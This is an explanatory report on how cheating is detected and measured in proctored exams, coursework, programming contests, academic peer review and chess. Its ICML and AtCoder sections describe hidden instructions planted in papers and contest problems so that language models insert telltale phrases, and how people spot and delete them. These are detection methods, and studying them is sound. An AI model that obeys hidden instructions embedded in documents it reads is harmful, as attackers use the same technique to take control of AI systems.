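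| Students | Number | Software flagged | Reviewers suspected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheats | 6 | 0 | 1 |
| Honest, including five acting nervously | 24 | 0 | 1 |

The highest suspicion level, 51, went to an honest student. Three of the cheaters used a virtual machine, a simulated computer running inside the real one, to look up answers where Proctorio could not monitor them. A fourth photographed the questions and sent them to a friend. The other two took voice calls, and the reviewers caught one of them, whom Proctorio had locked out several times when she switched screens.

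Bergmans and colleagues then used their knowledge of who had cheated to look for settings that would have exposed each of the six students. For three of them, no settings put the student among the 20% with the highest suspicion levels, the group that another Dutch university recommends checking by hand.

The webcams showed nothing below the students' chests, and the room scans were often blurred or missed the desk. The reviewers found full recordings so boring that they all switched to clicking through the moments the software had flagged, so they were likely to miss anything the software missed.

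The sample included only six cheats, so a program that catches 39% of such students would still miss all six about one time in 20. The cheats were also more skilled than most students and could plan together. According to Motherboard's report, as copied on downes.ca, a Proctorio spokesperson replied by pointing to three larger studies. But none of them was a controlled experiment, so they couldn't measure how many cheats the software missed.

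Proctoring may still deter people. Bergmans and colleagues cite a study in which average scores in two online courses fell by 10–20% after the university introduced webcam proctoring, which suggests that some students had been cheating. In another study they cite, students without proctoring scored 3% higher and took 30% longer, and the researchers attributed the difference in scores to the anxiety of being watched. A fall in scores alone doesn't show whether proctoring reduced cheating or made students anxious.

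The Twente experiment did not compare students by skin colour or disability. Deborah Yoder-Himes and colleagues at the University of Louisville reported in 2022 that proctoring software was more likely to flag students with darker skin for review, possibly because face detection works less well on dark skin in poor light. When the software fails to detect a face, it may record that the student has left.

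Disabled students are at risk partly because Proctorio defines an abnormality as a difference between one student's behaviour and the group's average. A student who has a tic, or who looks away to concentrate, will differ from the average for reasons unrelated to cheating. Even in the Twente experiment, students were flagged for being restless, working on paper or having noise outside. A reviewer can dismiss such flags, but the students flagged most often will face the most scrutiny.

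Proctoring software can also create security risks. Computest's *Students vulnerable to hackers due to unsecured software* (2022) describes a flaw in Proctorio that let attackers get into students' online accounts. Proctorio fixed the flaw soon after Computest reported it.

### Response-time analysis

Exam software also records how long each candidate spends on each question, or item. A common statistical model predicts the natural logarithm of that time:

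expected log time = time demand of the item − speed of the candidate

Analysts estimate an item's time demand from many candidates' response times on it, and a candidate's speed from that person's response times across the exam. They then express the difference between the actual and expected log time as a z-score. On a log scale, taking twice the expected time counts as much as taking half of it.

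Suppose, in an invented case, that a typical candidate needs 90 seconds for an item, so its time demand is ln 90 = 4.50. A slightly fast candidate has a speed of 0.20. The expected log time is 4.30, or about 74 seconds. If the standard deviation is 0.40 and the candidate answers in 20 seconds, then

z = (ln 20 − 4.30) ÷ 0.40 = −3.3

A candidate working honestly would be this fast on about one in 1,800 answers. But an exam with 100 items and 1,000 candidates produces 100,000 response times, so more than 50 would be this fast by chance.

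A very fast correct answer to a hard question may mean that the candidate had seen it before the exam. If a candidate instead photographs each question and waits for an AI system's answer, the wait depends little on how hard the question is. The table gives an example in which the same candidate takes 60 seconds on each of three questions.

| Typical time for the item | Expected time for this candidate | z-score at 60 seconds |
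|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 25 seconds | +2.2 |
| 90 seconds | 74 seconds | −0.5 |
| 240 seconds | 196 seconds | −3.0 |

The candidate spends too long on the easy item and too little time on the hard one. Lichess looks for the same pattern when it flags chess players who spend nearly the same time on every move.

The 20-second answer has many innocent explanations. The candidate may have practised on a similar question, misread this one or guessed because time was running out. On a question with four options, a guess is right a quarter of the time, so a fast correct answer proves little. Some candidates skip a hard question, think about it while they work on others and answer quickly when they return. A slow answer may be due to a bad connection, a toilet break, dyslexia or reading in a second language.

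The model can also miss a candidate who has help throughout the exam, because the help affects the estimate of the candidate's speed, just as an engine raises a chess cheat's rating. Times that would otherwise look suspicious may then seem normal for that person. A cheat who knows that response times are checked can wait before answering.

### Returning to exam centres

Several institutions have stopped trying to detect cheating remotely and have returned candidates to in-person supervision. The Association of Chartered Certified Accountants (ACCA), a global accountancy body, stopped selling remote versions of its on-demand exams on 4 November 2025 and moved its scheduled exams to centres from March 2026. Countries without a centre are exempt from both changes, and one diploma, in sustainability, remains available remotely everywhere.

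ACCA's *FAQs on the limited availability of remote exams* attributes the limits to concern about security "as technology evolves" and does not mention AI. But Scottish Financial News' *ACCA abandons remote exams as AI cheating outpaces safeguards* reports the view of ACCA's chief executive, Helen Brand, that safeguards for online exams could no longer keep pace with cheating, particularly with AI. Kingsley Napley's *Accountancy regulators confront AI cheating in exams* (2026) lists medical needs among the exceptions, but ACCA's own notice says it will support disabled candidates in its centres.

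The Law School Admission Council runs the LSAT, an entrance exam for law schools, mainly in the United States. In February 2026 it announced that almost all candidates would have to take it at a test centre from that August. Krinsky, the council's chief of staff, gives security as the main reason in *Evolving How We Deliver the LSAT to Increase Test Security*, and adds that remote candidates have more technical problems. Krinsky doesn't mention AI.

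The council had already suspended online testing in mainland China after the October 2025 exam. In *Temporarily Suspending Online LSAT Testing in Mainland China*, Krinsky blames companies there selling cheating services for many standardised tests. The LSAT decision is therefore evidence that remote exams are hard to protect, but not that AI was the cause.

According to Krinsky's February announcement, remote candidates made up about 40% of all candidates but more than half of those whose scores the council held back for checks. A remote candidate was therefore at least one and a half times as likely to face a hold as someone in a test centre. A hold is not a finding of cheating, and the gap may partly exist because remote proctoring tends to produce more false alarms.

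Exams held only at test centres are harder for some people to reach. Ms. JD's *No Room for Flexibility* argues against restricting remote testing because it had let candidates in rural areas and abroad take the LSAT without delaying their applications. The Law School Admission Council still allows remote tests for people who have certain medical needs or live more than 180 miles or three hours' travel from a centre. According to Krinsky's *Registration Is Open for the 2026-2027 LSAT Testing Cycle*, a person will watch each remote test live.

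An exam centre doesn't stop all cheating either. The South Korean tax accountant used his miniature camera in a supervised exam. But an invigilator can search candidates and see their hands, and the exam body controls the computer, so a cheat has to bring in a device and use it unseen.

### Switching off AI services during the gaokao

During the 2025 gaokao, China's national university entrance exam, Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot suspended functions such as picture recognition in their AI tools Qwen, Yuanbao and Kimi to prevent cheating, as Ding reported in *Alibaba, Tencent freeze AI tools during high-stakes China exam* (2025). In 2026, 12.9 million people registered for the exam, according to Xinhua's *AI supports China's gaokao season, but comes with caveats* (2026).

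On 7 June 2026, the first day of the exam, the journalists 伍 and 霍 (2026) tested the restrictions by sending a picture of a mock exam paper to several chatbots from outside an exam site in Shenzhen (*高考期间禁用AI拍题答疑？*). ByteDance's Doubao replied that it had turned off the function to keep the gaokao fair and would restore it after each session. Once the exam had started, Yuanbao, Qwen and DeepSeek also refused.

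It is unclear whether the government ordered this. In late May, Doubao's customer service said official notices had not yet arrived, and Baidu said it had received no directive, according to City News Service's *AI Platforms to Restrict Exam Assistance Features During Gaokao* (2026). In Shan's *AI can assist preparation for taking 'gaokao' exams* (2026), Xie Yongjiang, a professor of internet law, offered the rationale that AI could hugely magnify even the smallest loophole in the exam's organisation.

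Restricting the chatbots during exam week can't produce a false accusation, because nobody has to identify who cheated. However, it inconveniences other people who want help with a photographed maths problem, and it can't stop a candidate from using a foreign service or a model stored on a phone. Nobody has published an estimate of how much cheating it prevents.

The restrictions therefore supplement the searches at the door. Bringing a phone, smart watch or smart glasses into the exam room counts as cheating even if the device is off. In 2026 Guangdong province told candidates to take off their glasses and put them on a desk for inspection (蔺, *Eyeglasses to be inspected to stop gaokao cheating*, 2026).

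### Programming contests

At the International Olympiad in Informatics in August 2026, an AI system outscored the best human contestant, with 535.4 points out of 600 to the human's 498.27 (Ginsburg, 2026, *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions*). The system had the same limits on time, internet access and submissions as the contestants.

The olympiad takes place in person, but many of the contests leading up to it are online. Giorgio Audrito, who leads the Italian team, said that online contests had become particularly difficult to organise (Raxmatullayeva, *From code to reasoning*, 2026).

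The USA Computing Olympiad (USACO), which selects the American team, used to hold four online contests a season. In 2026 it replaced the fourth with a supervised, invitation-only final (Harker Aquila, *Programming Club gears up for USACO amid contest rules rewrite*). USACO's *2025-2026 Finalists Announced* says the final was on 28 March and was the main basis for choosing who went to the training camp.

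USACO's announcement doesn't give a reason for the new final. The Saratoga Falcon, a student newspaper, reports that cheating had pushed up the cutoff scores. USACO had already tried certifying only the scores of students who started soon after a contest opened, comparing programs for copied code, and planting instructions to catch AI use. The online rounds still decide who gets an invitation, so a cheater can take an honest student's place in the final but will find it harder to do well there.

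The USA Mathematical Olympiad and its junior version made a similar change. Their 2026 exams, scheduled for 21–22 March, were to be the first held at official regional sites, with about 600 students invited, according to NYU Courant (2026).

AtCoder, a Japanese contest site, has kept its contests online but tightened its rules on AI. Its top-level Grand Contests allowed AI until AGC073. The organiser let that contest's results stand, because a penalty would have amounted to a retroactive law, and announced a ban for future contests, according to maroonrk's *About the AI Usage in AGC073*. Since October 2025, AtCoder has prohibited all generative AI in its main contests except for translating the problems, as set out in its *Regarding Rule Changes in ABC, ARC and AGC*.

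Since 29 March 2026, participants in the Grand Contests have also had to record their screens to earn certain ranking points. According to maroonrk, the recording must include every monitor, but not a tablet used for notes. It will show a chatbot open on the computer, but not one on a phone.

AtCoder plans "Human Only" and "With AI" divisions for its longer optimisation contests (AtCoder, *Generative AI Rule Changes for Short AHCs*). This may reduce cheating by giving people who want to use AI a legitimate place to compete, but the human division will still need a way to enforce its AI ban. The organisers of one educational game-development programme cancelled it after students submitted games made entirely with AI, according to PC Gamer's *Educational game dev program cancelled*.

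### Detector scores in coursework

Coursework is harder to move into a supervised room because students have weeks to read, draft and revise it. Many universities receive an AI score when students submit essays through Turnitin, a service best known for checking plagiarism. Staff are supposed to treat the score as a reason to look more closely, and Turnitin warns against using it as the only basis for action against a student.

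Vanderbilt University switched off Turnitin's AI detector in August 2023. The university had submitted about 75,000 papers to Turnitin in 2022. At Turnitin's claimed false-positive rate of 1%, the detector would have wrongly flagged about 750 of them. Vanderbilt also objected that Turnitin gave little detail about how the detector worked and that AI-text detectors were more likely to flag writing by non-native speakers.

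The best detectors now make fewer errors on ordinary human prose, which weakens Vanderbilt's first objection. Its complaint about secrecy still applies, because a student can't effectively challenge a score without knowing what produced it.

Scores are also harder to interpret where students are allowed to use some AI. Estelle Qiu, a scholar quoted by Shan, says her Australian university lets undergraduates polish their own writing with AI if they declare it. Detectors often flag such light editing, so a flagged student there may not have broken any rule.

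### What drafting histories can prove

A drafting history shows how an essay was written. Word processors can save earlier versions of a document, and some programs record every keystroke, deletion and paste. Students who wrote the essay themselves may be able to show an outline, false starts and paragraphs they moved around over several days.

The record shows how the words entered the document, but not where they came from. A student can read an essay from a chatbot on another screen and type it out. Keystrokes may reveal this, because people who are composing tend to pause between sentences and go back to revise, while people who are copying type more steadily. But a patient student can add pauses and corrections, and software can do so automatically.

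A student who pastes in an essay all at once may have written it in another program, dictated it or worked offline, so the paste doesn't prove cheating.

The table uses invented figures to show how much each kind of record should change a lecturer's mind. It assumes that 10% of students had a chatbot write their essay.

| Record | Honest students with this record | Cheats with this record | Probability of cheating |
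|---|---|---|---|
| One large paste | 30% | 90% | 25% |
| Gradual typing | 70% | 10% | 2% |
| Gradual typing, once most cheats copy by hand | 70% | 60% | 9% |

On these figures, gradual typing makes it much less likely that a student cheated, while a student who pasted text is still more likely to be innocent than guilty. But once cheats learn to imitate gradual typing, seeing it barely changes the probability of cheating from the original 10%. A history that shows real changes of argument is harder to fake than one that shows only slow typing, and a lecturer can ask the student to explain those changes.

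Keystroke records also intrude on students' privacy. If a university expects them, students who write by hand or use dictation because of a disability may find it harder to defend themselves. Before students start writing, a university that wants to rely on histories therefore needs to tell them which program to use and what it will record.

### Hidden instructions at ICML

Like most academic conferences, the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) asks researchers to review each other's papers before it decides which to accept. In 2026, its organisers caught reviewers who had agreed not to use AI and then used it anyway. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) describes how the organisers did this without judging the reviewers' style or recording how they wrote.

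ICML had two policies. Policy A banned any use of language models in reviewing, while Policy B allowed reviewers to use them to understand a paper and polish a review. Reviewers stated their preference, and ICML assigned Policy A only to those who had chosen it or said they would accept either. Authors could require Policy A for their own papers only if they were willing to follow it as reviewers, according to ICML's *Intro LLM Policy*.

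The organisers built a dictionary of 170,000 phrases and drew two at random for each submitted paper. They then added hidden text to the paper's PDF instructing language models to include both phrases in their reviews. If a reviewer gave the file to a chatbot and pasted its answer into the review form, the review would usually contain both phrases. In tests shortly before the submission deadline, most models followed the instruction more than 80% of the time.

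The organisers found and deleted 795 reviews in which 506 Policy A reviewers had broken the rule, about 1% of all reviews. They also deleted every review by the 51 reviewers who had used AI in more than half of their reviews, and removed those reviewers from the reviewer pool.

The heaviest penalty was rejection of the reviewers' own submissions. ICML required submitters to nominate a "reciprocal reviewer" for each paper to help review other papers. If that person broke Policy A, the organisers rejected the paper they were nominated for without considering its merits. They rejected 497 papers, about 2% of all submissions, connected to 398 reviewers. The other 108 flagged reviewers were not reciprocal reviewers for any active submission.

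### Why a planted signal is stronger than a judgement of style

Suppose an honest review contains ten phrases from ICML's dictionary. The organisers drew the paper's two phrases at random, so the chance that both are among those ten is about (10 ÷ 170,000)², or one in 289 million. ICML received about 80,000 reviews. Even if all were honest and each contained ten dictionary phrases, the expected number of false matches would be about 0.0003. Agarwal and colleagues calculated a probability of 0.0001 that at least one Policy A review would be wrongly flagged.

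Someone who judges style can't make this calculation, because nobody knows how often honest reviewers write like a chatbot, and the rate varies with their first language, subject and habits. The two phrases are unrelated to these, so a reviewer who writes formal, predictable English is no more likely to use them by chance than anyone else. Unlike a watermark, the signal needed no help from AI companies, because ICML put it into the paper.

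An honest review could contain the phrases for reasons other than chance. A reviewer who discovered the hidden instruction might quote it to warn the organisers, so a person checked every flagged review for this. In principle, a program that reads PDFs aloud could also read the instruction to a blind reviewer, so an accused reviewer still needs a chance to explain. Some of the reviewers wrote to the organisers and accepted responsibility, which supports the method in those cases.

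The false-positive rate is low, but the detection rate is unknown. The 80% figure applies only when a model has read the PDF, and a reviewer can still delete the phrases or rewrite the text. If a reviewer types rough notes into a chatbot and asks for a finished review, the chatbot never receives the instruction. The trick was also public for almost the whole review period. Agarwal and colleagues accept that they may have caught only the most careless users, so the true share of reviews that broke the rule is probably higher than 1%.

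The method may become less effective as models improve. Attackers also hide instructions in documents to take control of AI systems, so developers are trying to make their models ignore such instructions.

AtCoder seems to have used a simpler version in April 2026. A participant copied a contest problem and found a hidden sentence telling AI systems to name a variable "votqi" and not to explain why. *Atcoder's way to prevent generative AI* (xhsy20231024, 2026) advised others to delete the sentence in future contests. Once such a name is public, an honest participant might also use it as a joke. ICML's phrases differed from paper to paper, so learning one pair did not reveal the others.

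### Objections to ICML's penalties

The phrases show that a language model contributed to a review, but not how much it wrote or how good the review was. Agarwal and colleagues say they are not judging the reviewers' intentions or the quality of their work. A reviewer who pasted in one AI-written paragraph could therefore lose a paper as easily as a reviewer who never read the submission.

Rejecting a paper also punishes co-authors who may not have known how their colleague was reviewing. The organisers' best answer is that everyone had notice, because ICML's *Peer-review Ethics* warned that a breach of the AI policy could lead to the rejection of every submission that listed the reviewer as an author. The warning makes the penalty predictable, but it doesn't give co-authors a practical way to prevent the breach.

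The penalties also disrupted the conference. Some rejected papers already had a full set of reviews, and some other papers needed new reviewers. Agarwal and colleagues expected some people whose papers they had rejected to stop responding, leaving still more work for others.

The method suits ICML's rule because Policy A banned all use of AI, so any use was a breach. Another machine-learning conference, ICLR, allowed AI in 2026 if authors and reviewers disclosed it, and said it would reject papers that used it extensively without disclosure. Planted phrases could show that someone had used AI, but ICLR would still have to decide whether the use was extensive.

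## Surveys of how common cheating is

ICML's hidden phrases could expose only the reviewers who left them in, and every other detector also misses an unknown number of people. A survey can reach those people because it asks everyone. But asking directly tends to understate cheating, because cheats have a reason to lie. Even in an anonymous survey, they may feel ashamed or doubt that their answers will stay anonymous.

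### How randomised response works

Randomised response, which the statistician Stanley Warner introduced in 1965, uses chance to hide each person's true answer. For example, a survey might tell people to roll a die in private before answering whether they have cheated. Anyone who rolls a six says yes, whatever the truth, and everyone else answers honestly.

If 600 people take part, about 100 will roll a six and say yes. If 150 people (25%) say yes in total, the other 50 must come from the 500 who answered honestly, so 10% of those 500 are cheats. In general, if π is the share of cheats, then

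share of yes answers = 1/6 + (5/6) × π

π = (0.25 − 1/6) ÷ (5/6) = 0.10

The researcher learns the rate of cheating without learning who cheated. If the rate is 10%, 60 of the 600 people are cheats, and all 60 say yes whatever they roll. About 90 of the others also say yes because they roll a six, so a person who says yes has only a 40% chance of being a cheat.

This protection makes the estimate less precise. With 1,000 respondents and a true rate of 10%, the margin of error is about 3.2 percentage points, compared with 1.9 for a direct question that everyone answers honestly. Matching the direct question's precision would take three times as many people.

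The method also depends on people following the instructions. Honest people may dislike saying yes to something they haven't done. If one in ten of those who rolled a six said no, the estimate would fall from 10% to 8%. Cheats can also still lie, and no is the safest answer for them.

### Cheating among German club players

Schu and Haller (2025), in *Cheating and Doping in Chess*, used birthdays instead of a die. Between April and June 2024, they ran an online survey of 1,924 German club players who were at least 16 and had an official rating. For each sensitive topic, respondents thought of someone they knew, such as their mother. That person's day of birth within the month determined whether the respondent answered a harmless question about the birthday or the question about cheating. The researchers saw only the yes or no, so they couldn't tell which question a respondent had answered.

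Of the 1,550 people who answered the item on online chess, 331 (21.4%) said yes. The published variance implies that about 34% of the respondents got the harmless question, to which about half would say yes. Those answers account for 17.3 of the 21.4 percentage points. The remaining 4.1 points come from the 66% who got the real question, which means about 6.2% of that group said yes (4.1 ÷ 66).

| Setting | Respondents | Estimated share who cheated in the past year | 95% interval |
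|---|---|---|---|
| Online | 1,550 | 6.2% | 3.1–9.3% |
| In person | 1,832 | 7.1% | 4.3–9.8% |

The intervals overlap too much for the survey to show which kind of cheating is more common. Both figures cover help from any forbidden source, including other people, and not just from engines.

The questionnaire also asked directly about particular methods. Of 1,850 in-person players, ten admitted to following a game with an engine, eight to getting information from an electronic device, five to using a second board and 25 to taking advice from someone else. At most 2.6% of players therefore admitted to any of these, well below the indirect estimate of 7.1%. One would expect this gap if people hide cheating when asked directly.

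The online answers don't fit that explanation as well. 9.2% directly admitted taking advice from another person during an online game, more than the 6.2% estimated for all forbidden sources together. Sampling error could just about account for the difference. Some players may also not have thought of a friend's remark as a forbidden source of information.

Schu and Haller expect their figures to be too low, because cheats may have lied or abandoned the questionnaire. But confused or careless answers would push the figures up. If nobody had cheated and 5% of respondents had picked yes or no at random, the estimate would still have been about 2.5%. Only one person failed the survey's attention check, so carelessness was probably rare. Confusion is harder to rule out, because 37% said they had taken part in a "fictitious competition", which the researchers suspect many had misunderstood.

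Schu and Haller also did not survey a random sample of German players. They recruited through posters, social media, a chess magazine, a streamer and chess officials, so people interested in the subject may have been more likely to respond. Players rated between 1600 and 2200 were overrepresented, and people under 20 were underrepresented. The shortage of young players may matter, since the estimate for online cheating was 10.0% among players aged 50 or under and 2.7% among older ones. However, they made 45 such estimates for different groups, and a gap of that size could arise by chance among them.

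Randomised response has produced much higher figures in athletics. *Doping in elite sports assessed by randomized-response surveys* estimated that 43.6% of competitors at a world championship and 57.1% at the Pan-Arab Games had doped in the past year, although elite athletes routinely take drug tests. The researchers tested their estimates under many assumptions about respondents who disobeyed the instructions and concluded that they had probably not overestimated doping.

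### A share of people is not a share of games

The German survey counts anyone who cheated at least once in a year. It doesn't show how often they cheated, so it can't be used to estimate the chance that a particular opponent is getting help. Suppose 1,000 people each play 500 online games in a year, and 62 of them cheat. The share of games in which someone cheats depends almost entirely on how often those 62 do it.

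| Games in which each cheat has help | Share of all 500,000 player-games |
|---|---|
| 1 of 500 | 0.01% |
| 25 of 500 | 0.3% |
| 250 of 500 | 3.1% |

This also makes it hard to compare the survey with Chess.com's closures, which amount to about 0.5% of active users a month.

Regan estimates that one player in 10,000 cheats over the board. The survey's figure of 7.1% is about 700 times as high, and the difference between counting people and counting games can't fully explain the gap. If each player in that 7.1% had cheated in only one tournament out of ten, about 0.7% of tournament performances would still have involved cheating, or 70 times Regan's rate. The rest of the gap may come from the survey's broader definition of cheating, errors in either estimate, or the type of event. Regan's data come from FIDE prize events, while most of the German respondents played in local or regional leagues,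 where an arbiter may not be watching for phones.

Players' opinions don't show which figure is closer to the true rate. In the German survey, 40% agreed at least somewhat that engines threaten the integrity of chess and 43% disagreed. Most respondents to Chess.com's *Fair Play Survey Results* did not see cheating as a crisis. These answers can't be converted into a perceived rate and compared with the 6.2% figure, because someone can believe that cheating is common but harmless, or rare but very damaging.

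### What students say they do with AI

Student surveys mostly use direct questions, and their headline figures combine cheating with ordinary study. *Student Generative AI Survey 2026* (Stephenson and Armstrong, 2026) covers 1,054 full-time UK undergraduates, whom a polling company questioned in December 2025 for the Higher Education Policy Institute, a think tank. Of these, 94% had used generative AI to help with assessed work. The table shows some of these uses.

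| Use of AI for assessed work | Have done it | Consider it acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| Explaining concepts | 61% | 58% |
| Summarising an article | 49% | 50% |
| Suggesting research ideas | 40% | 46% |
| Structuring thoughts | 39% | 43% |
| Generating text and editing it before including it | 25% | 23% |
| Including AI text directly | 12% | 15% |

The share of students who had put AI text directly into assessed work rose from 3% in the 2024 survey to 8% in 2025 and 12% in 2026. These figures don't measure misconduct, because the survey didn't ask whether the assignment allowed AI text, and some courses now encourage or require students to use AI. The figures also don't distinguish one pasted sentence from a whole essay.

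YouGov's *How are UK students really using AI* found that 3% of students had submitted a whole piece of graded work made by AI without editing it, and 8% had done so after editing. The total was 15% when it included those who had used AI for only a section. The poll questioned 1,027 UK students at British universities in June and July 2025, according to Times Higher Education's *Quarter of students ‘believe AI-assisted work will go undetected’* (2025).

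Between 41% and 58% of the students who had submitted AI-made work called doing so unacceptable, depending on the type of use. If that range holds for the whole 15%, between 6% and 9% of all students had submitted AI-made work that they considered unacceptable. Kernohan reports in *Are students really that keen on generative AI?* that 93% of all students polled considered it unacceptable to create assessed work with AI.

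Times Higher Education's *Majority of students deny using AI when forbidden, study finds* (2026) describes a survey of more than 6,000 students at seven UK universities that covered forbidden use, which comes closer to measuring misconduct. Of the AI users, 67% said they would not use it for any part of an assessment if told not to. Among habitual users, 5.2% admitted using it "most of the time" or "always" when they knew it was forbidden. If "habitual users" means the 68% who used AI in their studies, that is about 3.5% of all students. This figure excludes students who break the rule only occasionally and any who lied.

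Students who fear being accused of cheating have a reason to lie in surveys. In the Higher Education Policy Institute's survey, 42% said the risk of an accusation made them less likely to use AI. Randomised response could reduce that fear, but the three surveys above used direct questions.

Estimates of total AI use also vary widely. The figure was 66% in YouGov's 2025 poll and 71% in a later YouGov survey of over 2,300 students, according to FE News' *UK Student AI Use Hits 71% as 75% Face ‘AI Detector Anxiety’* (2026). The Higher Education Policy Institute found 95% for any kind of use, but it used a long checklist that includes translation tools and automatic video captions. People who would answer no to a general question about AI may recognise something they do on such a list.

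### Counts of proven cases

Universities' records contain far fewer cases than the surveys might suggest, and many don't show which cases involved AI. The University of East Anglia confirmed 1,473 cases of plagiarism, collusion and related offences between the 2019/20 academic year and May 2025, according to its reply to a freedom-of-information request, *FOI_25-147 Academic misconduct and artificial intelligence* (2025). It gave no figure for AI because it doesn't routinely record those cases separately and estimated that checking every file by hand would take more than 245 hours.

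Durham University has a category for AI, but its central records cover only the most serious cases. In *No AI-related misconduct referrals since 2023/24*, an article in the student newspaper *Palatinate*, Davey (2026) reports that departments had referred no AI cases to the university's discipline committee since that year. The committee had fewer than five potential cases of any kind in 2023/24, and at least two students were expelled for collusion and AI use. The committee's figures exclude any cases that departments handled themselves.

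Durham had about 21,150 students in 2024/25. If they behaved like the students in YouGov's poll, about 630 would have at some point submitted a whole piece of AI-made work without editing it. The comparison is rough because the poll covered only UK undergraduates and asked about their whole time at university. But the gap would still be wide even if the estimate of 630 were far off.

A low count partly reflects how universities look for and prove cases. Durham uses no AI-text detector and relies on staff to report suspicious work. Josh Fleming, director of strategy at England's higher education regulator, the Office for Students, said in November 2026 that such detectors are not reliable enough to use in discipline, according to ifeng.com's summary of a Financial Times report. Wonkhe's *AI policies (and related misconduct policies) across the UK* (2026), which reviewed the procedures of all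 140 UK universities, found that universities increasingly depend on students' declarations, oral examinations and admissions of misconduct. Where a case rests on an admission, a student who keeps denying misconduct may never be counted.

### What the gap can mean

The same number of proven cases can come from very different amounts of cheating. The table describes two invented universities. Each has 10,000 students, 1,500 of whom have submitted some AI-made text, the same share as in YouGov's poll.

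| | University A | University B |
|---|---|---|
| Submitted AI-made text | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| Broke a rule by doing so | 1,200 | 60 |
| Staff noticed | 72 (6%) | 36 (60%) |
| University proved it | 18 (25%) | 18 (50%) |

University A misses nearly all the students who cheat, while University B allowed most of its students to use AI. The survey and the count of 18 cases are not enough to distinguish the two universities. Doing so would require a record of what each assignment allowed and an estimate of how often staff notice a breach.

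Permitted use probably explains most of the gap between the share of students who use AI for assessed work (94%) and the small number of proven cases of cheating. The most common use was asking for explanations, which many courses allow. The University of Bath sets some assessments that exclude AI and others that assume students will use it, so a student there could report using AI without having broken any rule.

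Missed cases are a better explanation for students who submit AI-made work while calling it unacceptable. Two-thirds of students in YouGov's poll thought a university would probably detect work created entirely by AI. At Reading, markers flagged only 6% of such scripts, although that test took place in 2023 and covered one subject.

Differences in definition widen the gap further. Surveys often ask whether a student has ever done something, while universities usually count cases by year. A department may also deal with a first offence informally, or record AI use as plagiarism. A fall in recorded cases is also ambiguous, because it could mean that a university has replaced essays with supervised exams or that staff have stopped reporting their suspicions.

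## Accusations, hearings and the cost of error

Researchers can use anonymous surveys to estimate how many people cheat, but a disciplinary panel has to decide whether one particular person did, often with evidence much weaker than a discovered phone or a confession.

### A phone and a signed declaration

In 2019 the Latvian-Czech grandmaster Igors Rausis was 58 and ranked 53rd in the world. Officials at the Strasbourg Open reportedly found a phone in a toilet, and Rausis signed a declaration that it was his. "I simply lost my mind yesterday," he said, according to Scroll.in. FIDE's ethics commission took away his grandmaster title and banned him for six years, Doggers reported in *Rausis Loses GM Title, Gets 6-Year Ban For Phone Cheating*.

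This is about as strong as evidence in chess gets, because neither the phone nor the declaration depends on a judgment about his moves. But a phone found during one game is weak evidence about earlier games. Although Rausis had been under suspicion for some time, the discovery could not show how much of his 2686 rating he owed to an engine. A hidden phone also does not prove that its owner used an engine, as Shevchenko's case showed.

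### Hans Niemann: online admissions and in-person suspicion

In September 2022 Magnus Carlsen, then world champion, lost to the 19-year-old American Hans Niemann in the third round of the Sinquefield Cup in St. Louis. Carlsen withdrew from the tournament and implied that Niemann had cheated. The day after the game, Chess.com removed Niemann from its site and its Global Chess Championship, which had a $1 million prize fund. Niemann then admitted in an interview that he had cheated online when he was younger, but said he had never cheated over the board.

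Chess.com published a 72-page report on Hans Niemann in October 2022. It concluded that he had probably cheated in more than 100 online games between July 2015 and August 2020, including some for prize money. According to Doggers in *Niemann Has Likely Cheated In More Than 100 Online Chess Games*, the company's software and staff had found suspicious play, and Niemann then privately confessed to cheating as recently as 2020.

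TarjeiJS writes in *Carlsen Not Guilty On 3/4 Counts In Niemann Ruling* that Regan later examined the report for FIDE and reached a lower figure. Both articles appeared on Chess.com, which was a party to the dispute.

| Source | Online games | In-person games |
|---|---|---|
| Niemann | Admitted cheating at 12 and 16 | Denied ever cheating |
| Chess.com | Probably cheated in more than 100 games | No concrete evidence |
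| Regan | Cheated in 32 to 55 games | No statistical evidence |

The two counts differ by a factor of about two or more, but Niemann had admitted too little by either count. Regan's analysis included games from 2017, when Niemann was neither 12 nor 16, and from August 2020, after he had turned 17. Some of the games were rated, though Niemann had spoken of unrated ones.

Chess.com had designed its tools for fast online games, so they were less suitable for in-person chess. The company compared Niemann's improvement between the ages of 11 and 19 with that of other leading players, including Alireza Firouzja and Bobby Fischer, and called him the fastest-rising top player in modern classical chess. This is weak evidence of cheating, because one player in any group must have risen fastest, and Chess.com made the comparison after people had begun to suspect Niemann.

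Regan analysed the Sinquefield Cup and 13 other in-person tournaments from the previous three years. Carlsen objected that the method would miss a player who got help with only one move per game. Regan roughly estimated that a cheat would need help on three moves per game, over six to nine rounds, for the test to have a fair chance of catching them. In the earlier example of a nine-game tournament, three assisted moves per game would add at most 27 engine matches and raise the z-score by about 3.5. Under FIDE's rules, that is enough to support other evidence but not to establish in-person cheating on its own.

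Two leading grandmasters, whose names FIDE did not publish, also reviewed the games. Neither thought Niemann had cheated, although one found some of the games "somewhat suspect".

Smerdon commented that Chess.com's report moved the probability of in-person cheating towards 50%, wherever a reader had started. He and others had started at 10–20%, and some people at more than 80%. A single piece of evidence can't move both groups towards 50% if they agree on how strongly it points to cheating. A report three times as likely to appear if Niemann had cheated in person as if he hadn't would raise a 15% probability to 35% and an 80% probability to 92%. The groups could move towards each other only if they had expected different things from the report. Someone who had been sure that Chess.com held proof, for example, might take the lack of it in the report as a sign of innocence.

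### How the Niemann dispute ended

In October 2022 Niemann sued Carlsen, Carlsen's company, Chess.com, its executive Daniel Rensch and the grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura for defamation. He demanded $100 million from each, according to ChessBase's *FIDE Ethics Commission fines Carlsen 10,000 euros*. A court dismissed part of the case in June 2023 and the parties settled that August, so the court never decided whether Niemann had cheated in person or whether the defendants had defamed him.

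FIDE's Fair Play Commission found no evidence that Niemann had cheated in person, considered Carlsen's accusations about those games unfounded, and referred Carlsen to the federation's disciplinary panel. The panel nonetheless cleared him of making a reckless or manifestly unfounded accusation. FIDE's *Decision on the Magnus Carlsen / Hans Niemann case* explains that Niemann's confession and Chess.com's report had given Carlsen reasonable grounds for suspicion. The panel also cleared him of two other charges but fined him €10,000 for withdrawing without a valid reason, when he could have complained confidentially to the organisers.

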